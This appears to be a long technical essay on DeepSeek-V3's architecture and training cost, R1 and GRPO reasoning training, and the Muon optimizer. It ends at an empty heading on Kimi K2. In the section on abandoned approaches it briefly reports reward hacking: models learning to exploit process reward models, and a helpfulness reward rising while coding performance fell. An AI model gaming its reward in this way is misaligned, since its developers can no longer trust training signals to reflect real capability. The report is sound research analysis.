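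The ablations, in which Dai and colleagues changed one part of the design at a time, support both adding a shared expert and splitting experts into smaller ones. Adding a shared expert to GShard improved most scores, and each further round of splitting improved the overall result. When they switched off the shared expert in a finished model and activated one more ordinary expert instead, the loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414. That increase is less informative than it looks, because the model had trained with the shared expert always on and was bound to do worse without it. When they trained separate models with one, two and four shared experts, the losses were 1.808, 1.806 and 1.811.

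The advantage held at larger scale. A model with 16 billion weights matched DeepSeek's dense 7-billion-weight model on most tests with about 40% of the computation, though it did worse on several school and university exam questions.

Each layer of V3 after the first three has 256 ordinary experts and one shared expert, and the router picks eight of the 256 for each token. According to Zhao and colleagues, training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 394 billion for a dense Qwen model with 72 billion weights and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B.

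Some of the design suits DeepSeek's hardware. The company trained on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower links between chips to comply with American export rules. Tokens have to travel between machines to reach their experts, so DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four machines. A laboratory with faster links would gain less from that rule.

### Balancing the experts

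Without some correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few favourite experts. The others hardly train, and the chips holding the popular ones keep all the rest waiting. Google's designs dealt with this by adding a penalty, called an auxiliary loss, to the training objective:

α × Σ fᵢ·Pᵢ

Here fᵢ measures how many tokens expert i receives, Pᵢ is its average routing score and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty also changes the weights in ways unrelated to predicting text. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* that a weak penalty left the load uneven and a strong one made the model worse.

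Their replacement, which they developed at DeepSeek, works outside the training objective:

1. Every expert starts with a bias of zero.
2. For each token, the router adds the biases to the experts' scores and picks the experts with the highest totals.
3. The layer combines the chosen experts' outputs using the original scores, without the biases.
4. After each batch, the program adds 0.001 to the bias of every expert that received fewer tokens than average and subtracts 0.001 from the bias of every expert that received more.

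In a model with a billion weights, the busiest expert received 4% more than an equal share of tokens, compared with 72% more under the penalty. Prediction improved much less, with perplexity falling from 9.56 to 9.50.

Another earlier method, Expert Choice, gets perfect balance by letting each expert choose its tokens. But each expert chooses among all the tokens in a text at once, so whether it takes an early token depends on later ones. Wang and colleagues calculated that in a nine-layer model this could leak about 50 bits per token, enough for the model to identify the next token from the leak instead of learning to predict it.

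DeepSeek repeated the comparison for V3 on models with 229 billion weights. The bias method raised scores from 70.7 to 74.5 on grade-school mathematics and from 40.2 to 46.3 on a coding test, but the score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell from 68.3 to 67.2.

In a smaller experiment in the same report, DeepSeek tried a penalty that balances the load over a whole batch. It reached the same validation loss as the bias method, 2.253, while the older penalty, which balances within each text, reached 2.258. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from balancing over the batch, which lets a mathematical text make heavy use of the experts that specialise in mathematics. A closed laboratory that already balanced over whole batches would have had little to gain in quality from DeepSeek's method. V3 also kept a very weak penalty, with α at 0.0001, to prevent extreme imbalance within a single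 text, so its training is not entirely free of auxiliary loss.

### 8-bit training and multi-token prediction

Large training runs commonly used 16-bit numbers for their multiplications. V3 used 8-bit numbers for most of them, which in theory doubles the speed. Because 8 bits cover a narrow range, programs scale a table of numbers to fit, and one very large entry can squash all the others towards zero. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in groups of 128, or in blocks of 128 by 128 for the weights, so an outlier could distort only its own group or block. The H800 also loses precision when it adds up long series of 8-bit products, with errors of nearly 2% in one test, so DeepSeek's program moved the running totals into 32-bit form at short intervals.

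In trials on two smaller models, the loss from 8-bit training stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that Nvidia's chips had supported 8-bit training for some time, but say no large open-source model had used it before V3. DeepSeek therefore showed publicly that the method works in a very large run, so others don't have to find this out for themselves. Closed laboratories could buy the same chips and may already have been training this way.

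Multi-token prediction came from a Meta paper published earlier in 2024, as Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* notes. V3 has one extra layer that predicts the token after the next one, so the model learns from two predictions at each position in the training text. Meta's version made its predictions in parallel, while DeepSeek's second prediction builds on the first.

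In DeepSeek's large-scale test, the extra layer raised the coding score from 44.5 to 53.7 and the grade-school mathematics score from 72.3 to 74.0. The general knowledge score fell from 67.5 to 66.6, and the loss on ordinary text barely changed. Wang and Kantarcioglu object that DeepSeek didn't count the extra training time and should have compared the model with a baseline trained for longer.

After training, the model can also use the layer to draft a token ahead, then check it in the next step. Zhao and colleagues report that the draft is right 80% to 90% of the time, which makes the output 1.8 times as fast.

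### The $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per H800 hour. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, extending the context took 119,000 and post-training took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. The company ran 2,048 chips for a little under two months.

"DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" states that its training cost estimate excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The report includes some of these experiments. DeepSeek tested multi-token prediction, the balancing method and 8-bit arithmetic on models about the size of V2, using roughly 540 billion, 578 billion and a trillion tokens respectively. If each test needed two runs, the three comparisons took about 18% as much computation as V3's pretraining. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how many other experiments the company ran but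 did not report.

The figure also excludes salaries, data and the purchase of the chips. Creative Strategies' *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that staff make up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing a frontier model. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, put DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate them. Those servers also do other work, so calling $1.6 billion the cost of V3 would be just as misleading.

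The narrower claim looks sound. Anyone can check the model's size from the weights, though not the number of training tokens. At 250 billion operations per token, training on 14.8 trillion tokens would have required each chip to sustain about 390 trillion operations per second, well within its rated speed. DeepSeek had shown that a run this cheap could produce a model this good, which was what rivals needed to know.

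### Amodei's two predictions

In January 2025, after DeepSeek's next model, R1, had caused a panic in the stock market, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was the real innovation. He singled out DeepSeek's management of the key-value cache and the way it had pushed mixture of experts further than before, the two parts of the design described above.

He then made two predictions that partly conflict. He wrote that American and Chinese laboratories would soon apply DeepSeek's efficiency innovations, "to the extent that US labs haven't already discovered them", to multi-billion-dollar models. He also predicted that American companies would soon match the fall in costs. They "won't do this by copying DeepSeek", he wrote, but because their own costs were already following the same downward trend.

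The two statements are compatible if American laboratories already had most of the ideas and would pick up the remainder. To support this, Amodei described efficiency ideas as compute multipliers, where a 2x multiplier halves the computation needed for a given result, and wrote that every frontier company regularly finds them. He guessed that together they cut the cost of a given capability about fourfold a year. V3 came most of a year after Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training and was, by his estimate, about twofold worse, so a cost eight times lower would have been normal. Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". If that means $30 million, V3 was only about five times cheaper, a smaller drop than the trend would predict.

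The conclusion depends heavily on Amodei's guess of fourfold progress a year. His team had measured 1.68-fold a year in 2020, though he thought the pace had risen a lot since. At the older rate, a year of progress and the same twofold allowance would make a model only 3.4 times cheaper, so V3 would be ahead of the trend and DeepSeek would have had something worth copying.

Amodei had good reason to play down DeepSeek's originality. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and he was arguing for strict controls on chip exports to China, a case that would look weaker if clever methods could replace chips. His praise for DeepSeek's cache and mixture-of-experts methods is therefore more credible than his claim that nobody would need to copy them. Still, he was forecasting what the industry would do, and he didn't disclose that Anthropic had adopted anything from DeepSeek.

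### The evidence of adoption in closed models

Outsiders can only infer whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used latent attention in their closed models of 2025 and 2026, unless a disclosure or well-sourced report has been overlooked. Amodei's account suggests that spending figures won't help. He expected companies to put every saving into smarter models, so a laboratory that had adopted latent attention might spend as much as before.

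The closest thing to a report of closed laboratories borrowing from DeepSeek comes from SemiAnalysis, which wrote in 2026 that frontier laboratories such as OpenAI serve their models with two techniques that DeepSeek also uses. One set of chips processes the prompt while another generates the answer, and the experts are spread over many chips. The DeepSeek-V3 report describes such a system in detail, with groups of 320 chips generating answers and one expert on each chip. But SemiAnalysis doesn't suggest that OpenAI learned these techniques from DeepSeek, and Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work for separating prompt processing from answer generation.

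According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debrief* (July 2025), R1 cost over 90% less per output token than OpenAI's o1. Other companies' reasoning models then became much cheaper, and OpenAI cut the price of its flagship by 80%. The timing is consistent with companies borrowing DeepSeek's methods, but equally consistent with ordinary competition. Latent attention in particular is a poor explanation for the price cuts, because a company normally has to build it into a model before pretraining and can't add it to one already on sale.

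The models that can be inspected suggest that OpenAI and Meta did not adopt latent attention. OpenAI kept grouped-query attention in gpt-oss, released eight months after V3, and Meta kept it in Llama 4, which otherwise resembles V3 in outline. On a long text, the 128-token windows in gpt-oss reduce its cache to an average of about 512 numbers per token and layer, slightly fewer than V3's 576. This is easier because gpt-oss is a much smaller model, but the same windows may let OpenAI's closed models do without latent attention.

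## DeepSeek-R1 and the publication of reasoning training

In September 2024 OpenAI showed that reinforcement learning could teach a model to reason at length, but kept the method secret. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a method that gave similar results, along with the trained weights. Anyone, including OpenAI, could then use and improve DeepSeek's method.

### What OpenAI announced and what it withheld

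OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers a question. In the chain, it tries an approach, checks the result and starts again if something is wrong. Google researchers had already shown in 2022 that models do better when a prompt leads them to write out their steps. OpenAI's advance was to use reinforcement learning to train the model to reason this way. On the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 9% of the problems with one attempt at each, and o1 solved 74%.

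OpenAI's o1 announcement named reinforcement learning as the method and showed accuracy rising steadily with more training and more time to think, so rivals could expect more spending to bring further gains. It also included sample chains of thought from o1-preview, an early version. OpenAI did not disclose the algorithm, the rewards or the training problems, and users of the product saw only a summary of the reasoning. The company listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the full reasoning. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI didn't want rivals to train on it.

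Outsiders had to guess how o1 worked, and published research led many of them to process reward models, which grade every step of a solution, whereas an ordinary reward depends only on the final answer. DeepMind and OpenAI researchers had both published on the idea. According to Synthesis AI's *Large Reasoning Models*, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University announced a plan in October 2024 to reproduce o1 with process rewards and tree search, in which a program explores many branching lines of reasoning. Within two months the laboratory reported that it got its best results by simply training a smaller model on o1's answers. *Large Reasoning Models* also describes a roadmap for reproducing o1 that another group published in December, again with process rewards and search among the main components.

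### How GRPO works

DeepSeek had already published its reinforcement learning algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), seven months before o1 appeared. GRPO simplifies proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017 and which became the usual algorithm for reinforcement learning on language models. Some of what DeepSeek later released therefore came from research that OpenAI had published.

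One round of GRPO goes like this:

1. The model answers the same question several times. It picks tokens at random according to its own probabilities, so the answers differ.
2. A program scores each answer, for example 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program subtracts the group's average score from each score.
4. It divides each result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. The outcome is the answer's advantage.
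5. Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens of answers with a negative advantage less probable, under a limit on how far the model may change.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to one formula, where r is an answer's score:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

If the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The two correct answers together get as large a push upwards as the six wrong ones get downwards. If only one answer had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a rare success counts for more. If all eight answers had been right, or all wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

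The limit in step 5 uses the ratio ρ between a token's new probability and its probability when the model wrote the answer. Training maximises the smaller of two quantities:

ρ·A and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A

The clip function holds ρ between the two bounds. PPO users commonly set ε to 0.2, so a token in a good answer adds nothing more to the objective once it is 1.2 times as probable as before. GRPO also subtracts a small penalty when the model drifts from a reference copy of itself. If R is the reference copy's probability for some text divided by the current model's, the penalty is R − ln R − 1. This is zero when the two probabilities are equal and 0.31 when the current model's is half the reference copy's.

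According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, the company set ε to 10 for R1. Taken literally, the formula then lets a token in a good answer become 11 times as probable before the limit applies, and the limit never applies to wrong answers. The penalty for drifting from the reference copy had a weight of only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced that copy every 400 steps. DeepSeek reported that a lower ε cuts off learning for many tokens and a higher one risks instability. A team that had kept ε at the customary 0.2 might have concluded that the approach worked poorly.

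### What GRPO removes

PPO needs a second network, the value network, which is usually about as large as the model itself. It predicts the final score at each point in an unfinished answer, and training compares the outcome with that prediction. A long chain of thought may begin with a mistake and correct it 5,000 tokens later, so the final score is hard to predict from the first half. GRPO replaces the prediction with the average score of a group of answers to the same question. Removing the value network saves a great deal of memory and computation.

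DeepSeek compared the two algorithms on a set of mathematics problems, using a model with 16 billion weights. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when λ, one of PPO's settings, had its usual value of 0.95, but came close to GRPO when λ was 1.0. At 1.0, PPO relies least on the predictions of the value network, which GRPO does not have.

According to DeepSeek, carefully tuned PPO gets about the same results as GRPO, which mainly needs less computing power and tuning. A closed laboratory with ten times DeepSeek's computing power and years of experience with PPO could therefore have managed without GRPO.

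### R1-Zero

DeepSeek built its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, from the base version of V3. DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of good answers, suspecting that human examples would limit what the model tried. A short template was used to tell the model to reason before answering. The reward gave equal weight to a correct result and to following the format, and none to the reasoning itself.

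Training took 10,400 steps. In each step, the model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared in the early stages and became common after step 8,000. Scores and answer lengths jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to about 65,000 tokens.

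Using more tokens per question does not by itself explain the gain. GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the same AIME problems in one attempt, and 13.4% when DeepSeek had it answer each problem 64 times and took the most common answer. A model that reasons at length can notice its error and go back, whereas independent attempts don't build on each other.

Some of the ability may have come from pretraining. DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages it trained V3 on contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* (Nolan, 2025) reports a stronger claim by the White House's AI czar, that DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's outputs. To test whether pretraining explained the ability, DeepSeek applied the method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model released a month before o1, so its training data can't have included o1's reasoning. The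 version that Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions solved 7.9% of the 2024 AIME. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's version solved 22.3%, still far below R1-Zero. The gain was similar on the 2025 contest, where the scores were 4.6% and 18.1%. It is unclear from the report whether DeepSeek ran this experiment, and so was already pursuing this approach, before OpenAI announced o1.

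### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was unpleasant to use. It switched between English and Chinese in the middle of its reasoning and was bad at following instructions. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model in four stages:

1. DeepSeek collected R1-Zero's reasoning on thousands of problems and kept the solutions that were correct and readable. People and language models rewrote them in a conversational style, and the base model trained on the result.
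2. GRPO training on problems with checkable answers followed, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. The improved model produced about 600,000 correct reasoning examples. DeepSeek added some 200,000 others, such as writing and translation, and trained the base model on the mixture.
4. A last round of GRPO combined checkable problems with general requests, which separate reward models scored for helpfulness and safety.

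| Model | AIME 2024 | IFEval (following instructions) | Codeforces rating (competitive programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 46.6% | 1,444 |
| R1 after stage 1 | 59.0% | 71.7% | 1,534 |
| R1 after stage 2 | 74.0% | 72.0% | 1,687 |
| R1 after stage 3 | 78.1% | 78.1% | 1,746 |
| R1, final | 79.8% | 83.3% | 2,029 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 79.2% | not reported | 2,061 |

The few thousand rewritten examples in stage 1 made the model better at following instructions but much worse at mathematics, and it took two more stages to recover that ability. In stage 4, DeepSeek used the helpfulness and safety rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that these rewards were feasible only once the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust.

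R1 beat o1 on 5 of the 11 benchmark results that DeepSeek could compare, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. It did worse on factual questions (30% against 47%) and on a test of code editing (53% against 62%). DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it couldn't easily use o1 from mainland China. Two checks support the claim that R1 roughly matches o1. On the 2025 AIME, which took place after R1's training, R1 solved 75% and o1 about 80%. ARC Prize, which runs an outside test of unfamiliar visual puzzles, found that R1-Zero, R1 and o1 at its low-compute setting all scored about 15% to 20%, compared with 5% for GPT-4o.

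A later version of the report put the cost of this training at $294,000, or 147,000 chip-hours at $2 each. More than two thirds of that went to R1-Zero. As Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes, the figure excludes the roughly $6 million spent on V3 and DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on smaller models. Still, the training took only about 5% as many chip-hours as V3. A laboratory that already had a strong base model could add reasoning very cheaply if it knew how.

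### The approaches DeepSeek dropped

Unusually, DeepSeek described several of its failures. It had tried process reward models and found three problems with them. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether a step is correct before the solution is finished. The model being trained also learns to exploit the reward model, which would then need expensive retraining.

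DeepSeek tried tree search, which had beaten the best human players at Go, but it did not work for training reasoning. A board game has a limited number of legal moves at each turn, while the number of ways a text can continue grows exponentially. When DeepSeek capped the number of branches, the search got stuck on mediocre solutions. It also needed a value network to guide each step, and a good one was as hard to train as it is in PPO.

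Learned reward models caused problems even in R1's training. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's Codeforces performance fell. DeepSeek also reported that early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion weights failed to improve on the AIME, and that the method began to work at 32 billion and above. The Qwen2-Math result suggests that size isn't the only factor, since a 7-billion-weight model already specialised in mathematics did improve.

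These disclosures helped other teams avoid the same detours, which teams trying to replicate o1 were then taking. It is less certain how much they helped. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*, written just after the release, observed that replication efforts were already moving strongly away from explicit search.

### What closed laboratories already had

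The central idea was not new to OpenAI. Mark Chen, a research executive there, wrote on X in January 2025 that DeepSeek's paper showed it had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Chen had an interest in asserting that OpenAI was first, but his word "independently" is hard to reconcile with the accusation that DeepSeek had merely copied. DeepSeek had published GRPO before OpenAI announced o1, which supports him. Still, the work was independent only in a loose sense, since OpenAI's announcement had already told everyone that reinforcement learning on chains of thought was the right direction.

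OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, praised R1 mainly for what it delivered at its price, in a post that Futurism quotes. In his essay on DeepSeek, Amodei called R1 much less interesting than V3 because it essentially repeated what OpenAI had done with o1. He attributed R1's success to timing. Reasoning training was so new that a small amount produced large gains, so for the moment several companies could produce good reasoning models. He called this a "crossover point" and expected it to pass quickly as everyone spent more, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Amodei had the same reason to play down R1 as he had with V3, but Chen, who was in a position to know, wrote a post that supports his assessment.

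Anthropic and Google may not have needed R1 either. Google had released an experimental reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, in December 2024. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) includes a word-of-mouth claim, with no named source, that Anthropic had rebuilt reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Reproducing a result in a trial is much less than having a product ready, but if the claim is even roughly right, Anthropic had the essentials months before DeepSeek published.

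The best evidence that a closed model uses GRPO comes from Mistral. *Magistral*, published in June 2025, reports that the company trained its first reasoning models with a modified GRPO. Mistral released the weights of the smaller model but kept those of the larger one, Magistral Medium, private. Mistral's use of GRPO is weak evidence about the three leading companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have far more computing power and so less to gain from dropping the value network.

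R1 also influenced how OpenAI presents its products. Unlike o1, R1 showed users its whole chain of thought. Amodei suspected that this explained much of the attention R1 received, but stressed that it was an interface choice unrelated to the model, as Willison noted at the time. Soon after R1's release, Altman told users on Reddit that OpenAI would show more of its models' reasoning, and he credited R1 for the change of mind. This was the only influence of R1 that OpenAI openly acknowledged.

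Outsiders can only infer what closed laboratories learned about training from R1. The laboratories could read that simple rewards for correct answers were enough to train reasoning in a 671-billion-weight model, that a very loose limit on how much the model could change at each training step helped, and that process rewards and tree search had not worked well. A laboratory still using chips for tree search could have stopped, while one that had already settled these questions learned only that its rivals now knew the answers too.

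### News of a success

According to International Intrigue, Altman had earlier posted that it is "(relatively) easy to copy something that you know works" and hard to do something new without knowing whether it will work. On this view, the most valuable information OpenAI revealed in September 2024 was that o1 existed.

Epoch AI calls the rush to repeat a known success the "four minute mile" effect. Its clearest example is the response to DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of proteins far better than any earlier program. Within seven months, and before DeepMind published the details, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. The other example is reasoning models. Several laboratories followed o1 with their own within months, in some cases using several times less computing power.

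In both cases, researchers knew something about how the earlier system worked, as well as that it worked. The RoseTTAFold team knew the outline of AlphaFold 2's architecture, though not its training methods, and those who followed o1 knew that it used reinforcement learning. Knowing the general approach spares a laboratory much of the trial and error, but it still needs the resources and skill to work out the rest. After o1, the Shanghai and roadmap groups knew that reinforcement learning worked but still put their hopes in process rewards and search, while DeepSeek, with a large base model and a tested algorithm, succeeded.

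The effect also has limits for a laboratory with few chips. Epoch AI points out that even if such a laboratory understood a new method on the day of its release, it would need perhaps three months for a training run, while the leader made further progress. Chinese companies such as MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power on experiments than on final runs, which suggests that they need trial and error even when they copy. Epoch AI adds that companies with plenty of chips can also copy the others, most easily when the others publish.

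DeepSeek-R1 had the same effect again. Its report showed that a simple recipe was enough to train a reasoning model and, unlike OpenAI's announcement, explained how to do it.

### Corrections to GRPO

Within months other researchers were finding flaws in the recipe. The best-known set of fixes is DAPO, a 2025 variant from a team led by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which uses it, sets out the changes:

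- GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. Long wrong answers get off lightly. DAPO averages over all the tokens in the group.
- With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60% before the limit applies, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. DAPO sets a separate, higher upper limit so that unlikely but useful tokens can become established.
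- DAPO drops groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, since they carry no information.
- It also drops the penalty for drifting from the reference copy, which held back exploration.

DeepSeek had partly dealt with two of these problems by using a very high ε and a very small penalty.

Researchers still disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. The sum of the correct answers' advantages roughly measures how much a question counts in training. For a group of eight answers, that sum is 4 when four are correct and 2.65 when one is. Without the division, the sums would be 2 and 0.875, so dividing gives relatively more weight to questions the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. Dr. GRPO, another 2025 variant, omits the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) traces the differences between the three algorithms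 to how each treats the standard deviation. One paper it cites defends the division as necessary, and another argues that subtracting the group's mean is a mistake when answers are simply right or wrong.

Researchers continue to publish variants of GRPO. *Beyond KL Divergence* (2026) cites half a dozen papers on the method and its variants. Alibaba's Qwen team developed one of them, group sequence policy optimization, which applies the limit on change to the whole answer instead of to each token. Any laboratory that trains with GRPO, open or closed, can use this research without having to do it itself.

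Researchers have also applied the method in areas where R1 was weak. DeepSeek admitted that R1 couldn't use tools such as calculators and search engines. *AgentMath* (2025) trained a model to use tools for mathematics with GRPO and two of the DAPO fixes, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) still starts from GRPO, without the reference penalty. R1 also had little training in software engineering because testing each attempted repair took too long. SWE-RL instead compared the model's repair with the one human programmers had made, which a simple program can do quickly. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the resulting model solved 41% of the real software problems in a standard test, the best result at the time for a medium-sized model.

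The method still depends on a reliable way to check answers. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training problems because it could not grade them reliably. For writing, it relied on human-made examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, and it said that scaling pure reinforcement learning to such tasks was an open problem.

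## Muon: an optimizer proved at scale by open-weight models

For about a decade, nearly every laboratory trained its models with the same optimizer, Adam, or its variant AdamW. Researchers proposed many replacements, which Michael Crawshaw, a mathematician quoted in the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026), calls a "giant graveyard of algorithms that nobody uses". Muon is an exception. It came out of a public speed contest in 2024, and Chinese companies then paid for the expensive tests of whether it would work in a very large training run.

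### What AdamW does with each weight

After each batch of text, the training program computes a gradient, which has one number per weight measuring how fast the loss would change if that weight moved. The simplest optimizer moves each weight slightly against its gradient to reduce the loss. Gradients are noisy because each batch is a small sample of the data, so most optimizers use momentum, a running average of recent gradients.

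AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight: m, the average gradient, and v, the average squared gradient. It then updates the weight w like this:

w ← w − η·(m/√v + λ·w)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and the weight decay λ is a small constant that pulls every weight towards zero. Dividing by √v evens out the steps across weights. If one weight has a steady gradient of 0.001 and another has a steady gradient of 10, m/√v is 1 for both, so they move the same distance. If a weight's gradient keeps changing sign, m stays near zero and the weight hardly moves.

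AdamW does this for each weight separately, without using the weight's row or column, even though most of a language model's weights belong to matrices.

### What Muon does with a whole matrix

A matrix turns one list of numbers into another. Any matrix M is a sum of separate channels. Each channel picks out one direction in the input, multiplies it by a number and sends it to one direction in the output. These multipliers are the matrix's singular values. In symbols, M = U·Σ·Vᵀ, where V holds the input directions, U the output directions and Σ the singular values.

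In the momentum matrix of a language model, a few singular values are usually far larger than the rest. An optimizer that followed it directly would spend nearly all of each step on a few directions. Keller Jordan, Muon's main inventor, speculated that the neglected directions matter for learning too. Muon therefore pushes all the singular values towards 1 and uses the result as the update:

1. Add the new gradient G to the momentum: M ← μ·M + G, where μ is usually 0.95.
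2. Replace M with O = U·Vᵀ, which has the same directions but singular values of 1.
3. Update the weights: W ← W − η·O.

Suppose the momentum has singular values of 10, 1 and 0.01. Plain momentum would move the weights a thousand times further in the first direction than in the third, while Muon moves them equally far in all three.

Computing U and V exactly is too slow to do for every matrix at every step. Muon approximates the answer with the Newton-Schulz method, which needs only matrix multiplication, something AI chips do very fast. The basic version repeats one step:

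X ← 1.5·X − 0.5·X·Xᵀ·X

Because X·Xᵀ·X equals U·Σ³·Vᵀ, the step keeps the singular vectors the same and changes each singular value s to 1.5s − 0.5s³. Repeating the step takes a singular value of 0.5 to 0.688, then 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999.

The trouble is with small values, which grow by at most half in each step. Muon first divides the matrix by its overall size so that no singular value exceeds 1, and this leaves many of them tiny. A value of 0.01 would reach only 0.076 after five basic steps. Jordan and his collaborators used a different polynomial:

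s → 3.4445s − 4.775s³ + 2.0315s⁵

This polynomial multiplies tiny values by about 3.4 at each step. The same 0.01 goes to 0.034, 0.118, 0.400, 1.093 and 0.699. The values never settle at 1, and even a value of exactly 1 drops to 0.70 in the next step. Jordan found that models trained just as well when the final values fell anywhere between about 0.7 and 1.3, so he gave up accuracy for speed.

Muon updates only the weight matrices in the network's hidden layers. AdamW updates the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers), the output layer and the weights that don't form a matrix.

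### The nanoGPT speedrun

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published nanoGPT, a compact program for training a small GPT model. Contestants in the nanoGPT speedrun try to train such a model to a fixed loss in the shortest time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. According to the Simons Foundation, the record was 45 minutes in May 2024. In October 2024 Jordan switched from AdamW to Muon, which made the record run 1.35 times as fast. The record is now 1.23 minutes, though many other improvements contributed to that.

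Jordan thought most new optimizers fail to live up to their papers because the researchers compared them with a badly tuned AdamW. He relied on the speedrun because it compares each entry with the previous record, which other people have already tuned hard. A step of AdamW also takes less time than a step of Muon, so anyone who could make AdamW learn as much from each batch could take the record by switching back to it. Seven people set the next 12 records, and all of them kept Muon.

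He published Muon as code and a blog post, with results on models of up to 1.5 billion weights. He wrote that he didn't know whether Muon would work for models of 20 billion weights or more trained on a trillion tokens, whether a large cluster of chips could share its matrix calculations, or whether it would help after pretraining.

### Moonshot's two fixes

In February 2025, Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, took up these questions in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su et al., 2025). The team found that Muon's advantage shrank as they trained larger models on more tokens, and traced this to two problems.

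The first problem was that the weights kept growing, because Jordan's version had no weight decay. Moonshot trained a model with 800 million weights on 100 billion tokens, about five times the usual amount for that size. Muon without weight decay led early on, but some weights became too large. Muon with weight decay ended with a lower loss than either AdamW or the original Muon. The speedrun was unlikely to reveal this, since its runs last minutes and weight decay did more harm than good there.

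The second problem was that the size of Muon's steps depended on the shape of the matrix. If all the singular values of an A × B matrix are 1, the squares of its entries add up to the smaller of A and B. Dividing by the number of entries gives a typical entry of

√(1/max(A, B))

which is 0.026 for a matrix of 1,536 by 1,536 and half that for one of 1,536 by 6,144. The larger matrix would learn more slowly for no good reason. Liu and colleagues multiplied each update by 0.2·√max(A, B), which makes the typical entry 0.2 whatever the shape. They chose 0.2 because AdamW's updates are usually between 0.2 and 0.4, so a team switching to Muon can keep the learning rate and weight decay it had already tuned for AdamW.

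To measure how much computation Muon saves, they trained five models of 399 million to 1.5 billion weights with each optimizer, after a systematic search for AdamW's best settings. Muon reached the same loss with about 52% of the computation AdamW needed. They then trained Moonlight, a model with 16 billion weights built to DeepSeek-V3's design, on 5.7 trillion tokens. They also trained a matching model with AdamW and compared the two after 1.2 trillion tokens. The Muon version scored higher on a coding test (37.2 to 29.3) and on competition mathematics (19.8 to 16.1). The AdamW version scored higher on a set of reasoning puzzles (45.3 to 43.2), and the two were level on general knowledge.

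Muon did not help much when introduced after pretraining. When Moonshot used it to fine-tune a Qwen model that Alibaba had pretrained, the results were about the same as with Adam. Switching optimizers between pretraining and fine-tuning tended to give worse results than using the same one throughout. A laboratory that wants Muon's full benefit therefore has to wait for its next pretraining run.

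Moonshot released its code, the finished model and checkpoints from along the way.

### Kimi K2 and proof at scale

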